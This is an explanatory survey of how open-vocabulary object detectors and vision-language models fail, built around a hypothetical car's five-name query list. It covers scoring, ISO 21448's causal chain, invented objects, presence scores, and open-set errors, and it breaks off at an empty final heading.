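# Classifying the failures of open-vocabulary perception models for safety analysis

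## Open-vocabulary detectors and the basic terms of safety analysis

Object detection means finding the objects in an image and giving each one a name and a position, usually as a rectangle drawn around it (a bounding box). Until the early 2020s, most detectors chose the name from a list fixed during training. An open-vocabulary detector takes the list as text when it is used, so someone can ask it to find a "tyre" even if it was never trained on labelled boxes of tyres. This is attractive for cars and robots because roads and warehouses contain more kinds of object than any labelled dataset. But these detectors also fail in their own ways. They report objects that are not there, give a listed name to something outside the list, or miss an object because of the query's wording.

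Safety engineers have terms for the ways technical systems go wrong, and safety standards rely on those terms. Many of them predate open-vocabulary detectors. Judging whether they fit these detectors requires knowing how a detector uses pixels and text to report an object, and what engineers mean by a fault, an error, a failure or a hazard.

Suppose a car has a front camera and an open-vocabulary detector. The detector must report anything lying in the car's lane, so that the car can brake or steer around it. Its engineers have given it a query list of five names: "car", "tyre", "bicycle", "pedestrian" and "cardboard box". Many of the difficulties arise because the detector must report any object but the list names only five kinds.

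### From image and text to a reported object

Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *InterHier*, describe the predominant design, which works in two stages. A component called a region proposal network first marks candidate regions in the image, wherever something looks like an object. The model turns each region into a vector, that is, a long list of numbers. A text encoder turns each name on the query list into a vector of the same length. Earlier training on captioned images has arranged the two sets of vectors so that a picture of a tyre and the word "tyre" point in similar directions. The model measures this with the cosine of the angle between a region's vector r and a text vector t:

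cos(r, t) = (r · t) / (‖r‖ ‖t‖)

The value ranges from −1 to 1, and the detector labels the region with the name that has the highest value. If the first stage proposes no region for an object, the detector misses the object without comparing it with any text.

The detector must still turn its similarity scores into a decision about what to report. *A Training-Free Framework for Open-Vocabulary Image Segmentation and Recognition* (2025) uses a common method, softmax, to convert the scores into shares that add up to 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. In the paper's worked example, scores of 1.3, 5.1, 2.2, 0.7 and 1.1 become 0.02, 0.90, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.02. Scores above 1 cannot be raw cosines, but detectors usually divide the cosines by a small constant first, which spreads them out. A fixed threshold then removes weak results. If the five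 scores belonged, in order, to the five names on the car's list, the detector would label the region "tyre" with a share of 0.90.

If we remove "tyre" from the list and change nothing else, the same formula raises the share of "bicycle" from 0.05 to 0.51. This happens because softmax only compares the names on the list with one another, and "tyre" had the largest share. The region looks no more like a bicycle than before, but with a threshold of 0.5 the car would now report one.

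Some designs reduce this problem. *F-VLM* (2022) adds a "background" option to the list for regions that no name fits. During training, though, every region that matches no labelled box counts as background, so the background can include real objects that nobody labelled. Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues trained OWL-ViT (*Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers*, 2022) to give each query a separate probability. Removing "tyre" from the list then doesn't change the score for "bicycle", and if all the scores are low, the detector reports nothing. With either method, the detector still can't return a name that nobody entered.

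A closed-set detector differs from an open-vocabulary one mainly in its last layer, which has one output for each trained class. Adding a class to it meant retraining, as *Spatial Reasoning in Foundation Models* (2025) notes. In an open-vocabulary detector, text vectors replace that layer, so a user can add a class by typing a word. This works surprisingly well. Minderer and colleagues removed all boxes of the rare classes in LVIS, a benchmark with 1,203 categories, from their training data. Their best model still scored 31.2 on those classes, against 34.6 on all of them. Many of the class names had very probably appeared in the captioned web images used to train the model, but without boxes. Minderer and colleagues also point out that closed-set detection is the special case in which the query list is the full list of classes. In any single run, an open-vocabulary detector is likewise limited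 to the classes on its query list.

The designs described so far combine image and text only at the end. *Grounding DINO* (2023) joins all the names into one input text and mixes image features with text features before predicting its final boxes. *WeDetect* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2025) points out that this fusion makes the image features specific to the query, so the model cannot reuse them for another list of names. Grounding DINO needs 31 passes and several seconds per image to cover the 1,203 names of LVIS in batches of 40. A car at 90 km/h travels 25 metres in each of those seconds. Fusion also complicates testing, because if the names on the list alter the features of the whole image, results from one list may not hold when even one name is added.

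SAM 3, a more recent model from Meta (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025, *SAM 3*), splits the decision differently. It takes a short noun phrase and returns every matching object with its outline and a score. The score is the product of a presence score, which estimates whether the named thing occurs anywhere in the image, and a match score, which estimates how well a particular candidate matches, given that the thing does occur. A candidate with a match score of 0.9 in an image with a presence score of 0.5 scores 0.45, below the cut-off of 0.5 used in the paper's evaluation. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) found in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* that a low presence score can block every detection in an image even where another part of the model responds to the concept. The split still helped overall in Meta's own comparison. Agreement on whether the thing was present rose from 0.77 to 0.82,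 on a scale that ends at 1, while the score for locating it fell from 65.4 to 63.4. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) notes that each phrase is a separate query, so the computation grows with the list of phrases, which is one practical reason why a car's list might be short.

A vision-language model that answers in text has no such list. An encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, and an adapter maps these into the space in which a language model represents words. The language model then processes the patches and the question together and generates an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in models that go on to output robot movements. Asked whether anything lies in the lane, such a model can answer "a mattress" although no engineer thought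 of mattresses. It is weaker at locating objects. Fu and colleagues explain that the model produces the digits of a coordinate as separate tokens, and that training treats them as words rather than quantities, which makes the boxes less exact. Generating tokens in sequence is also slow. Fu and colleagues' own variant, in which a detector proposes the regions and the language model only classifies them, ran 13 times as fast as a general vision-language model of similar size. It also restores a score for each object, which an engineer needs in order to set a threshold and which a plain text answer usually lacks.

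How widely these models are used in vehicles and robots is harder to establish than how they work. Li and colleagues report that developers are building vision-language-action models to plan the paths of self-driving cars, and that such models are already used in manufacturing, service delivery and farming. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes vision-language models as entering the perception systems of autonomous vehicles, alongside cameras, lidar and radar. Both works are surveys and describe these uses only in general terms. Meta's developers name robotics as an application of promptable segmentation. In *OPUS*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), who work at Megvii and the robotics developer X-Humanoid, present a detector that handles about 21 images a second with text queries. They tested it on general image benchmarks. Intended applications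 and benchmark scores do not show that any car in service relies on such a detector to decide when to brake.

### Counting errors against the ground truth

Suppose human labellers have drawn bounding boxes around four objects in the lane ahead in one camera frame: a stationary car, a tyre and two cardboard boxes. These labels are the ground truth, which is treated as correct. The detector reports three objects: the car, one of the cardboard boxes, and a "bicycle" that is actually a patch of shadow.

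The car and the cardboard box are true positives. The bicycle is a false positive, a reported object that matches nothing in the ground truth. The tyre and the second cardboard box are false negatives, real objects that the detector did not report. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 2 out of 3, or 0.67. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, here 2 out of 4, or 0.50.

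All this requires a rule for when a reported box matches a labelled one. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a labelled box is 60 pixels wide and 40 high, and a reported box of the same size is 15 pixels too far to the right, they share 45 × 40 = 1,800 pixels and together cover 3,000, so the overlap is 0.6. Kim and colleagues, like many others, require at least 0.5, so the report counts as correct. If the reported box is 30 pixels too far to the right, the overlap falls to 0.33. This counts as two errors, a false positive for the reported box and a false negative for the labelled one, although the detector responded to the object and only misplaced the box.

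The threshold on the score matters as much. Lowering it might recover the missed tyre but also cause the detector to mistake more shadows for bicycles. Researchers therefore often quote average precision, which summarises precision over the whole range of thresholds (the LVIS scores above are of this kind), but a car cannot use all those thresholds at once. Carion and colleagues similarly criticise average precision for not measuring whether a model's scores are calibrated, and they count only predictions with a score above 0.5.

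Two detectors can score almost equally on one benchmark and very differently on another. On COCO, a benchmark with a fixed list of everyday classes, LLMDet reaches an average precision of 55.6 and SAM 3 reaches 56.4. On Meta's own benchmark, which applies the 0.5 cut-off and includes many phrases for things that are absent from the image, LLMDet scores 6.8 and SAM 3 scores 55.7. Some of that gap must arise because Meta built the benchmark and much of SAM 3's training data with the same annotation process. Even so, similar scores on a fixed list of classes are evidently weak evidence of similar performance on free text.

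Free text makes the ground truth less firm because people can disagree about what a phrase covers, such as whether a "mirror" includes its frame. Carion and colleagues had three people annotate each phrase in part of their benchmark and scored each prediction against the annotation it matched best. A worse problem for safety arises if labellers mark only the objects on the query list, because an unlisted object, such as a mattress in the lane, then has no box in the ground truth. A detector that ignores the mattress loses no precision or recall, while one that reports it as a "cardboard box" incurs a false positive. That error counts the same as reporting a bicycle where there is only shadow, even though the "cardboard box" report would have warned the car of a real obstacle.

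### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of when one can justifiably trust a technical system, has terms for things that go wrong that do not correspond to false positives and false negatives. The standard reference is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). In their scheme, a system delivers a service to a user, which may be another system. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, and failure modes are the forms that departure can take. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error.

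In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie describes faults, errors and failures as a chain. An activated fault produces an error, the error propagates until it becomes a failure, and one system's failure can be a fault for the next. Suppose an engineer deletes "tyre" from the car's query list by mistake. This fault lies dormant as long as there are no tyres on the road. When one appears, the car's internal list of obstacles is missing the tyre, which is an error. When the car drives on without slowing down, that is a failure.

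Whether a missed object counts as an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The detector's job is to deliver a list of objects, so for the detector alone, leaving the tyre off the list is already a failure. For the car as a whole it is an error, which a radar might still compensate for. ISO 26262 defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed or observed value and the true or specified one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) quote this definition in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, and it fits the detector more directly. For perception, they take the true value to be the ground truth. Every false positive and false negative is then an error, whether or not it has any consequence on the road.

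Avizienis and colleagues also recognise two ways for a service to fail. It may not comply with its specification, or the specification may not adequately describe the function. The second possibility is harder to overlook with open-vocabulary detectors than with ordinary software. The fault behind an error is also hard to find, because a trained network that misses a tyre at dusk has no faulty line of code to correct. The definition of a fault allows for this by accepting a hypothesised cause, but it offers little help in finding one.

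### Functional safety and the safety of the intended functionality

Two standards for road vehicles roughly follow this distinction. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. It covers, for example, a short circuit in the camera or a bug in its driver software. The standard assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, addresses cases where that assumption does not hold. A system with none of the faults that ISO 26262 covers may still behave dangerously because it cannot perceive its surroundings correctly or is not robust to changes in them. ISO notes that this applies particularly to machine learning. Such causes are called functional insufficiencies, and the absence of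 unreasonable risk from them is called the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF.

A table in the introduction to ISO 21448 shows which standard covers each cause of hazardous events. It places functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms under ISO 21448 and attacks on a vehicle's security under ISO/SAE 21434. The division is less sharp than the table suggests, because ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, which lie in a design rather than in a broken part. ISO justifies the separate standard by saying that the two require different measures. Whether the scheme suits learned perception at all is still disputed. The standard formally applies only to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and ISO intends it especially for emergency intervention systems and for driving automation from level 1 (assistance with steering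 or speed) to level 5 (no driver needed). It therefore doesn't cover a warehouse robot with the same detector, although its reasoning isn't specific to roads.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima set out the causal chain that underlies the standard. A functional insufficiency does nothing until a triggering condition, some combination of circumstances in the scene, activates it. The component then gives an erroneous output, and this contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Hazardous behaviour leads to harm only where the scene allows it, for instance with an obstacle ahead, and where nobody reacts in time to prevent it. Here is the chain for two objects in the lane of the example car, whose list has its five original names:

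| Link in the chain | A mattress | A tyre at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The query list has no name that covers mattresses | The detector gives low scores to dark objects on dark asphalt |
| Triggering condition | A mattress lies in the lane | A tyre lies in the lane, the road is wet and the light is poor |
| Erroneous output | No object reported | No object reported |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not brake | The car does not brake |
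| Harm | The car hits the mattress and leaves the road | The car hits the tyre and leaves the road |

The triggering condition includes the missed object itself, together with whatever else contributed to the miss. Not every circumstance plays the same part. Czarnecki and Kuwajima observe that the colour of an obstacle affects the camera image, and so may help to trigger an error, but does not affect what happens once the car has failed to brake. Road friction is the reverse case: it has no effect on the image and a large one on the outcome. The presence of the obstacle counts on both sides. (They also stress that a single missed frame seldom matters, since harder braking a moment later can make up for it, while a persistent miss cannot be made good. And ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous.)

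The two columns look alike to the driver but differ in the first row. The mattress case is an insufficiency of specification, because the engineers specified the wrong thing. The tyre case is a performance insufficiency, because the specification was right but the detector met it too seldom. For an ordinary detector, Czarnecki and Kuwajima illustrate the first with a detection range chosen too short for the roads on which the car will drive, and the second with a detection rate that is too low. The specification for the whole vehicle can also be inadequate, for instance if it demands too little braking in a given situation.

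The difference matters because the two failures need different repairs. Even a detector that found every instance of its five names would have no correct name for the mattress, so the engineers would have to change the list or stop working from a list. The list already has a correct name for the tyre, so there they need a better model, another sensor or a lower speed at dusk. Some failures are harder to classify. If the detector gave the tyre a score of 0.45 and the threshold was 0.5, one could accurately blame either the model's low score or the engineer's high threshold.

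A closed-set detector's class list and trained weights come from the same process, and engineers test them together. With an open-vocabulary detector, someone can edit the list without changing the model, and so introduce an insufficiency of specification into a system that has already passed its tests.

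## Invented objects

Adding a name to a detector's query list creates another way for the detector to report an object that isn't there. If the engineers of the example car add "dog" to their five names, the detector must look for dogs in every frame, and nearly every frame has none. If it reports a dog on an empty road, the car may brake hard, and the driver behind may not react in time.

### What counts as an invented object

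An invented object is an object that the detector reports when there is no physical object of any kind at or near the reported position. The test is what was physically in front of the camera, not which boxes labellers have drawn on the image. Shadows, reflections and wet patches do not count as objects. A "bicycle" reported where a shadow falls on bare asphalt is therefore invented. A "bicycle" reported where a tyre lies is not invented, because the detector has only given a real object the wrong name.

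The table below separates invented objects from four things people easily confuse with them. The last column follows the usual scoring rule, under which a report is correct only if both its name and its box match a label.

| The detector reports | In the lane there is | Name for the case | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bicycle" | A shadow | Invented object | One false positive |
| "bicycle" | A labelled tyre | Mislabelled object | One false positive, one false negative |
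| "tyre", with the box too far to the right | A labelled tyre | Misplaced box | One false positive, one false negative |
| "tyre" | A tyre that the labellers overlooked | Real but unlabelled object | One false positive |
| Nothing | A labelled tyre | Omission | One false negative |

Four of the five rows contain a false positive, but the lane is empty in only one of them. In the fourth row, the detector is right and the labels are wrong. That row has the same score as the first, so someone has to check the image to tell them apart. A mattress reported as a "cardboard box" is an open-set error, because no name on the list fits the mattress, and it belongs with the mislabelled objects.

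Vision-language models that answer in text often do not give an object's position. A reviewer can then check only whether the object appears anywhere in the image, and a "bicycle" in the answer might come from a shadow or a misnamed tyre.

### Several meanings of "hallucination"

Most research on invented objects uses the word "hallucination", which also covers other errors. Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025), in *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to non-existent objects, wrong properties, made-up spatial relations and wrong counts. They mention a common division into perceptual hallucinations, which are claims about things that are not in the image, and semantic hallucinations, which misinterpret things that are. In their example, a model counts 12 cars in a car park, then 21 after re-examining parts of the image, so its first count had missed nine cars without inventing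 any.

*Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) defines an invented object more narrowly, as one that a caption asserts is in the image but that is absent. Counting these objects is still difficult because a caption can name an object without claiming that it is there. It may mention people only to explain what a bench is for, describe a ship in a painting, deny that any cars are visible, or offer a remote control as a guess. Hsu and colleagues collected 25,497 mentions of objects from captions that five vision-language models wrote for COCO images. They used a language model to judge from the text alone whether the caption asserted that each object was present, and used COCO's labels to determine whether it was.

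Two established metrics, CHAIR and THRONE, wrongly counted about half of the merely mentioned objects in these captions as hallucinations. CHAIR compares every named object with the labels, while THRONE uses a language model to judge whether the caption implies that the object exists. Hsu and colleagues also tested twelve automatic hallucination detectors, setting each threshold so that the detector flagged 10% of the correctly asserted objects. At these thresholds, the detectors flagged between 14% and 80% of the merely mentioned objects.

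This flaw matters more as models improve. LLaVA-1.5, the oldest of the five models, invented 28.2% of the objects it claimed were present, and only 1.3% of its mentions made no such claim. The four newer models invented between 5.7% and 8.9%, while mentions without a claim rose to between 4.2% and 5.0%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the four, every 1,000 mentions included about 63 invented objects and 50 that were merely mentioned. A metric that wrongly counts half of those 50 as invented adds 25 errors to the 63 real ones. For LLaVA-1.5, the same metric would add only 6 or 7 errors to 278 real ones per 1,000 mentions.

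A vehicle's software could make the same mistake as these metrics. If it only extracted the nouns from a model's answer, it would record a pedestrian from the answer "no pedestrians are visible."

### Counting every mismatch as a hallucination

Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, define hallucination broadly, as any difference between a model's output and the ground truth. They propose their method as a test that a model should pass before it is built into a vehicle. They took 1,000 daytime front-camera images from nuScenes, a public dataset of driving scenes, and had two people relabel them because other researchers had reported errors in the original labels. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.5-preview and LLaVA, all well behind the best models of 2026.

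The prompt named seven kinds of object (car, bus, truck, bicycle, motorcycle, pedestrian and traffic light). It told the model to list each one as often as it appeared on the road and to ignore pedestrians on the pavement. Let G be the list of objects in the ground truth and L the list that the model returns, both with repetitions. L \ G is then what the model lists in excess of the truth, and G \ L is what it leaves out. The number of hallucinations in an image is

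H = |L \ G| + |G \ L|

and the normalised rate divides this by the size of the two lists combined:

rate = H / |G ∪ L|

| | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images without any mismatch | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Average normalised rate | 73.3% | 50.8% | 41.0% |
| Listed objects not in the ground truth | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |
| Overlooked objects | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues describe the last two rows as numbers of responses, but several of the figures exceed 1,000, the number of images, so they must be numbers of objects. All three models missed more objects than they invented, GPT-4o by a factor of about 14. GPT-4.5 has the lowest overall rate but listed nearly two-thirds more absent objects than GPT-4o. An engineer worried mainly about needless braking would therefore choose GPT-4o, despite its higher overall rate.

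The formula also gives opposite errors the same score. Suppose a car and a pedestrian are on the road, and the model lists only the car. It has left out one object and added none, and the combined list has two entries, so the rate is 1/2 = 0.5. If only the car is on the road and the model lists a car and a pedestrian, it has added one object and left out none, and the rate is again 0.5. The first error may lead the vehicle to hit a person, while the second may make it brake for a pedestrian who isn't there.

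Mislabelling an object can also score worse than leaving it out, even though the vehicle would have some warning that something was there. If the model in the first scene calls the pedestrian a "bicycle", it has added one object and left out another. The combined list then has three entries, and the rate rises to 2/3, or 0.67.

The third row of the table doesn't give the number of invented objects directly either, and the true number could be higher or lower. The row also includes real objects with the wrong name and real pedestrians on the pavement whom the model should have ignored. But the lists contain no positions, so an invented car on the left cancels out an overlooked car on the right, and the image counts as perfect.

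### A self-check that rejects almost everything

A vehicle on the road has no ground truth, so Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also tried a check that works without it. LLaVA listed the objects in each image five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each of the last four lists supported the first. The first list passed if the average support was above 0.5. The idea is that a model tends to repeat what it really detects and vary what it makes up, so an invented object that appears in every list will still pass.

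The paper reports a precision of 91.94% and a recall of 8.26%. It treats a correct list as the positive case, so these figures don't measure how well the check catches hallucinations. Recall is the share of correct lists that passed, 57 out of 690. The paper's text defines a false positive as a hallucinated response that the check flagged as hallucinated, which would be a correct detection. Its table only makes sense if a false positive is a hallucinated list that passed. There were 5 of those, and 57 / (57 + 5) gives the reported 91.94%.

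On this reading, the check stopped 305 of 310 faulty lists (98%), but also 633 of the 690 correct ones. A vehicle that relied on it would have had a list to use for only 62 of 1,000 images. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and faulty lists, was 53%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The self-check results imply that 690 of LLaVA's lists were correct, but in the main experiment LLaVA got only 78 of the 1,000 images entirely right. The two figures must rest on different standards of correctness, so the self-check's 98% may not apply to hallucinations as the main experiment defines them. The models also took about six seconds to respond, which is too slow for emergency braking.

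### Deciding whether the thing is there at all

A detector that only ranks regions by how well they match a name always has a best region, even when the named thing is not in the image, so it also needs a way to reject that region. How often this matters depends on how often the queries are for absent things, and on a road nearly all of them are. With five names and 20 frames a second, the example car makes 100 decisions a second about whether something is present. If one in a thousand of these decisions is a false "present", the detector reports something absent every ten seconds on average.

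The simplest way to reject invented objects is to set a threshold on each region's score. Carion and colleagues, who developed SAM 3, argue that a region on its own often doesn't contain enough information to identify what it shows. A dark ring on asphalt might be a tyre or a manhole cover, and the rest of the image can help to distinguish them. But a component that must place a box precisely has to rely on local detail, and training it to use the whole image as well makes that harder.

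SAM 3 computes its presence score and its match scores in different parts of the model. Its decoder has 200 slots for candidate objects, each with its own match score. The decoder also has a learned vector called the presence token. A small network turns the processed token into the presence score, which all 200 candidates share.

When the named object is absent from a training image, the error is used to train the presence token but not the candidates' scores, which are meant to apply only when the object is there. When Carion and colleagues also trained the candidates to score low on such images, as is usual for similar detectors, the model's overall score fell from 54.0 to 52.2.

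The model still needs examples of absence to learn from. In SAM 3's main human-checked training set, 88.5% of the pairs of image and phrase are negative, which means that the phrase describes nothing in the image. Many of these are hard negatives: phrases for absent things that an earlier version of SAM 3 had nevertheless "found". To judge presence separately, Carion and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient:

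MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and TN are the numbers of pairs that the model correctly judges present and absent, and FP and FN are the numbers it wrongly judges present and absent. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. SAM 3 scored 0.44 without hard negatives, 0.62 with five per image and 0.68 with thirty, while its score for locating objects hardly changed. This gain of 0.24 is much larger than the 0.05 from adding the presence token, although Carion and colleagues warn that figures from different experiments are not directly comparable. The full model scored 0.82 and human annotators scored 0.94.

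Swapping FP and FN in the formula leaves the result unchanged. On a test set of 100 images with a pedestrian and 100 without, a model that misses the pedestrian in 20 images and never invents one scores 0.82. A model that finds every pedestrian but also reports a pedestrian in 20 of the images that have none gets the same score. SAM 3's score of 0.82 could therefore come from very different mixtures of these two errors, much like the rate of 0.5 in the example of the car and the pedestrian.

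The presence token's design also limits it, because all candidates share one presence score. A real pedestrian on the left therefore raises the final score of a doubtful candidate on the right. The token can prevent the model from inventing pedestrians on an empty road, but it gives little protection against an invented pedestrian in a crowd. A low presence score can also suppress a correct detection. *SAM3-LoRA* (Malaisree, Youwai and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from a test on damaged concrete in which SAM 3 had outlined the damage approximately, but the presence score was too low and the result counted as a complete miss.

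### How adaptation can undo the presence decision

Malaisree and colleagues also found that users can destroy this ability without noticing. They adapted SAM 3 to find cracks, broken concrete and water leaks in tunnel linings by training a small number of added weights. Ordinary labelled datasets list only what is in each image, so every training query named something present. The presence score then stopped depending on the text, and the adapted model returned the crack when asked for a "car".

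None of the usual metrics would have revealed this. Malaisree and colleagues report ten, all based only on queries for things that are present, and by those metrics the model had improved. The engineers of the example car could miss the same problem if they adapted their detector to local roads and tested it only on images of tyres, bicycles and boxes.

The remedy was to add negative queries, which name things absent from the image. With each image, the model also received the name of every kind of damage the image did not show and up to three everyday words such as "bicycle". Adding only a random sample of the damage names was not enough, because all three names ended up selecting the same region. Malaisree and colleagues describe the full set of negative queries as a mitigation, but their ten metrics cannot measure how well it works, for the same reason that they could not detect the problem.

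This remedy assumes that a missing label means a missing object. If the labellers overlooked a crack, the model learns to ignore cracks like it. Wu and colleagues avoid this by using images that someone has verified to lack the named thing. They train a separate copy of SAM 3's decoder to judge presence alone, without altering the features that the rest of the model uses. The model returns an empty result when the presence score falls below a threshold for that phrase. They choose each threshold to maximise balanced accuracy, which weights false reports of presence and absence equally. An engineer working on a vehicle might have good reason to weight them differently.

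### A robot searching for things that are not there

A robot that fetches things on request has to make the same decision from memory. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) studies a system that stores camera images as the robot moves around and must later say where an object is or that it isn't there. The paper tests it on recordings of eight apartments with 100 queries for each, of which 30% named objects that the apartment did not contain. Most versions first retrieve the five most promising images by comparing the query with either the images or their captions. A second stage then picks one image or rejects them all.

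Specificity in the table is the share of queries for absent objects that the system correctly rejected. Recall is the share of queries for present objects that it answered correctly.

| Method | Specificity | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Caption search, then a language model reads the captions | 8.5% | 76.8% |
| Caption search, then SAM 3 examines the images | 92.5% | 63.8% |
| Caption search, then a language model with SAM 3's scores | 77.5% | 78.3% |
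| SAM 3 on every stored image | 67.6% | 72.5% |

The language model alone almost never concluded that something was absent. Paul and colleagues explain that it may infer objects from their usual surroundings. If the captions mention a kitchen sink and a bottle of cleaner, it may conclude that there is dish soap too. This helps with real objects that no caption mentions but produces false reports when the object is absent. The F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall, reflects little of the improvement between the first two rows. It rises only from 64% to 76%, while specificity rises by 84 percentage points.

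Running SAM 3 on every image lowered specificity, because each additional image is another chance of a false report. With five images, the system wrongly accepted 7.5% of the absent objects, which would mean about 1.5% per image if the errors were independent. At that rate, specificity would fall to about 21% over 100 images, but it was still 67.6% when Paul and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 images per apartment. The false reports must therefore cluster, probably in the images most similar to the query, which the retrieval stage had already selected. For a car, this would mean fewer false reports over a long drive than if the errors were independent, but more of them in succession when something on the road resembles a listed object.

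Paul and colleagues repeated the test on a real robot in a university building, with 36 queries, 15 of them for absent objects. Caption search with SAM 3 made one false report. They give the specificity as 94.1%, although 14 out of 15 is 93.3%, and neither figure is precise with so few queries. The combination with the highest specificity also failed on more than a third of the objects that were present in the apartments. That failure rate may be acceptable for a robot that would otherwise make a wasted trip, but a car that missed a third of the obstacles in its lane would be dangerous.

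### Whether the category is worth having

Invented objects need their own term because "false positive" also covers mislabelled objects, misplaced boxes and real objects missing from the labels, which call for different responses. A car can still react to a real obstacle that has the wrong name, whereas an invented object makes it brake for nothing. But if the car's response depends on the name, for example if it drives over cardboard boxes but not tyres, a wrong name can be as dangerous as an invented object.

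Different failures also need different repairs. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gets no reflection from a bicycle that isn't there, so it can help reveal an invented object, but it can't easily correct the name of a real one. Training on concepts absent from the image mainly reduces inventions and wrong names. It doesn't correct a misplaced box, and the only remedy for an unlabelled tyre is to label it.

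The category is less useful for finding causes. In the causal chain behind ISO 21448, an invented object is an erroneous output, which very different insufficiencies can cause. A detector may mistake a shadow for a bicycle because the sun is low, and a language model may add dish soap because there is a sink. An engineer who knows only that an object was invented can't tell what to repair.

Ordinary scoring could isolate invented objects with three changes. Labellers would mark every physical object in the lane, including those not on the query list; a report would count as matched whatever name it gave the object; and a roughly placed box would be good enough. Any remaining false positive would be an invented object. Invented objects are therefore a kind of false positive, but the usual benchmarks don't count them separately. None of the studies above scored its results this way. Mahawatta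 Dona and colleagues had no position data, and the others judged absence by the object's name, so they counted both a misnamed tyre and a shadow as a bicycle that was not there. The studies show that models often report absent things, but not how often a car would brake for an empty road.

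## Errors caused by the query list and its wording

Someone must decide which objects an open-vocabulary detector should look for and which words to use for them. Either decision can cause an error, even in a model that otherwise works well. The example car's query list might have no name that fits a mattress, or it might have a suitable name that the detector responds to poorly.

### Objects that no name on the list fits

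Researchers knew about open-set errors, in which a model gives an unlisted object a listed name, long before open-vocabulary detectors existed. They called an object "unknown" if the model had never learned its class. Open-vocabulary models learn from web images that show almost every kind of object, so by that definition nothing may be unknown to them.

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, argued that these models still make a closed-set assumption through their query lists. However much a model has learned, it compares each region only with the names on its list, as if the list included every object it could encounter. *QueryAdapter* (2025) likewise notes that defining a set of queries reintroduces this assumption.

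*VL-SAM-V2* (2025) uses "open-set" and "open-vocabulary" interchangeably for detectors that look for categories on a list given by humans. An "open-set detector" in this sense accepts new names, but it can't necessarily tell when an object fits none of the names it was given. The field's terminology makes this limitation easy to overlook.

### A test in which every detection is wrong

Miller and colleagues ran a detector twice on each of 4,952 COCO images. In the first run, the query list held all 80 COCO classes, and they collected the correct detections. In the second run, they removed every class that the image contained from the list. For a picture of a dog on a couch, they removed "dog" and "couch" and left the other 78 names. Anything the detector reported in the second run was wrong, provided the labels were complete.

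Wrong detections do little harm if they have lower scores than correct ones, because a threshold can then remove them. Miller and colleagues therefore set the threshold to keep 95% of correct detections and measured precision, the share of remaining detections that were correct. Across seven detectors, precision was between 5.9% and 21.9%, using the best available measure of certainty for each. When the threshold was high enough for 95% precision, the detectors kept only 16.3% to 48.5% of their correct detections. Higher accuracy on the ordinary test did not guarantee a better result on this one, where the most accurate detector, ViLD, did worst.

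The largest of these error totals reflect a limit on the detectors' output more than a tendency to err. ViLD and OV-DETR each made 1,485,600 errors on 4,952 images, which is exactly 300 boxes per image. Detic and CORA each made 495,200, or exactly 100 boxes per image. Miller and colleagues applied no minimum score, so these detectors evidently returned as many boxes as their settings allowed, however low the scores.

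Recall is also defined unusually here, as the share of correct detections that survive the threshold rather than the share of real objects found. VLDet, the detector with 21.9% precision, made 14,751 correct detections in images with 36,781 labelled objects, so keeping 95% of those detections means finding about 38% of the objects.

The precision figures also depend on the mixture of runs. Half of the runs contained no labelled object that the detector could name correctly, whereas on a road even a short list probably covers most of the objects near the car. With a tenth as many of these runs, VLDet's precision at the same threshold would have been about 74%. The test shows that scores are poor at separating right names from wrong ones, but it doesn't measure the error rate in driving.

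Miller and colleagues' definition of open-set errors includes detections in the unlabelled background, so it does not separate these errors from invented objects. A "cat" reported on a bare wall counts as an open-set error, just like a "cat" reported where there is a dog.

The difference affects what the car should do with a doubtful report. *HKVLM* (2026) describes a model with a verifier, trained partly on queries for absent things, that withholds a name when the image doesn't support it. Withholding the name is right when the model reports a "cardboard box" on empty asphalt. But if the object is actually a mattress, withholding the name removes the car's only warning, and the car drives on. For obstacle avoidance, it would be better to reject the name but keep the bounding box, and treat whatever is there as an unknown object.

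### Adding names to catch everything else

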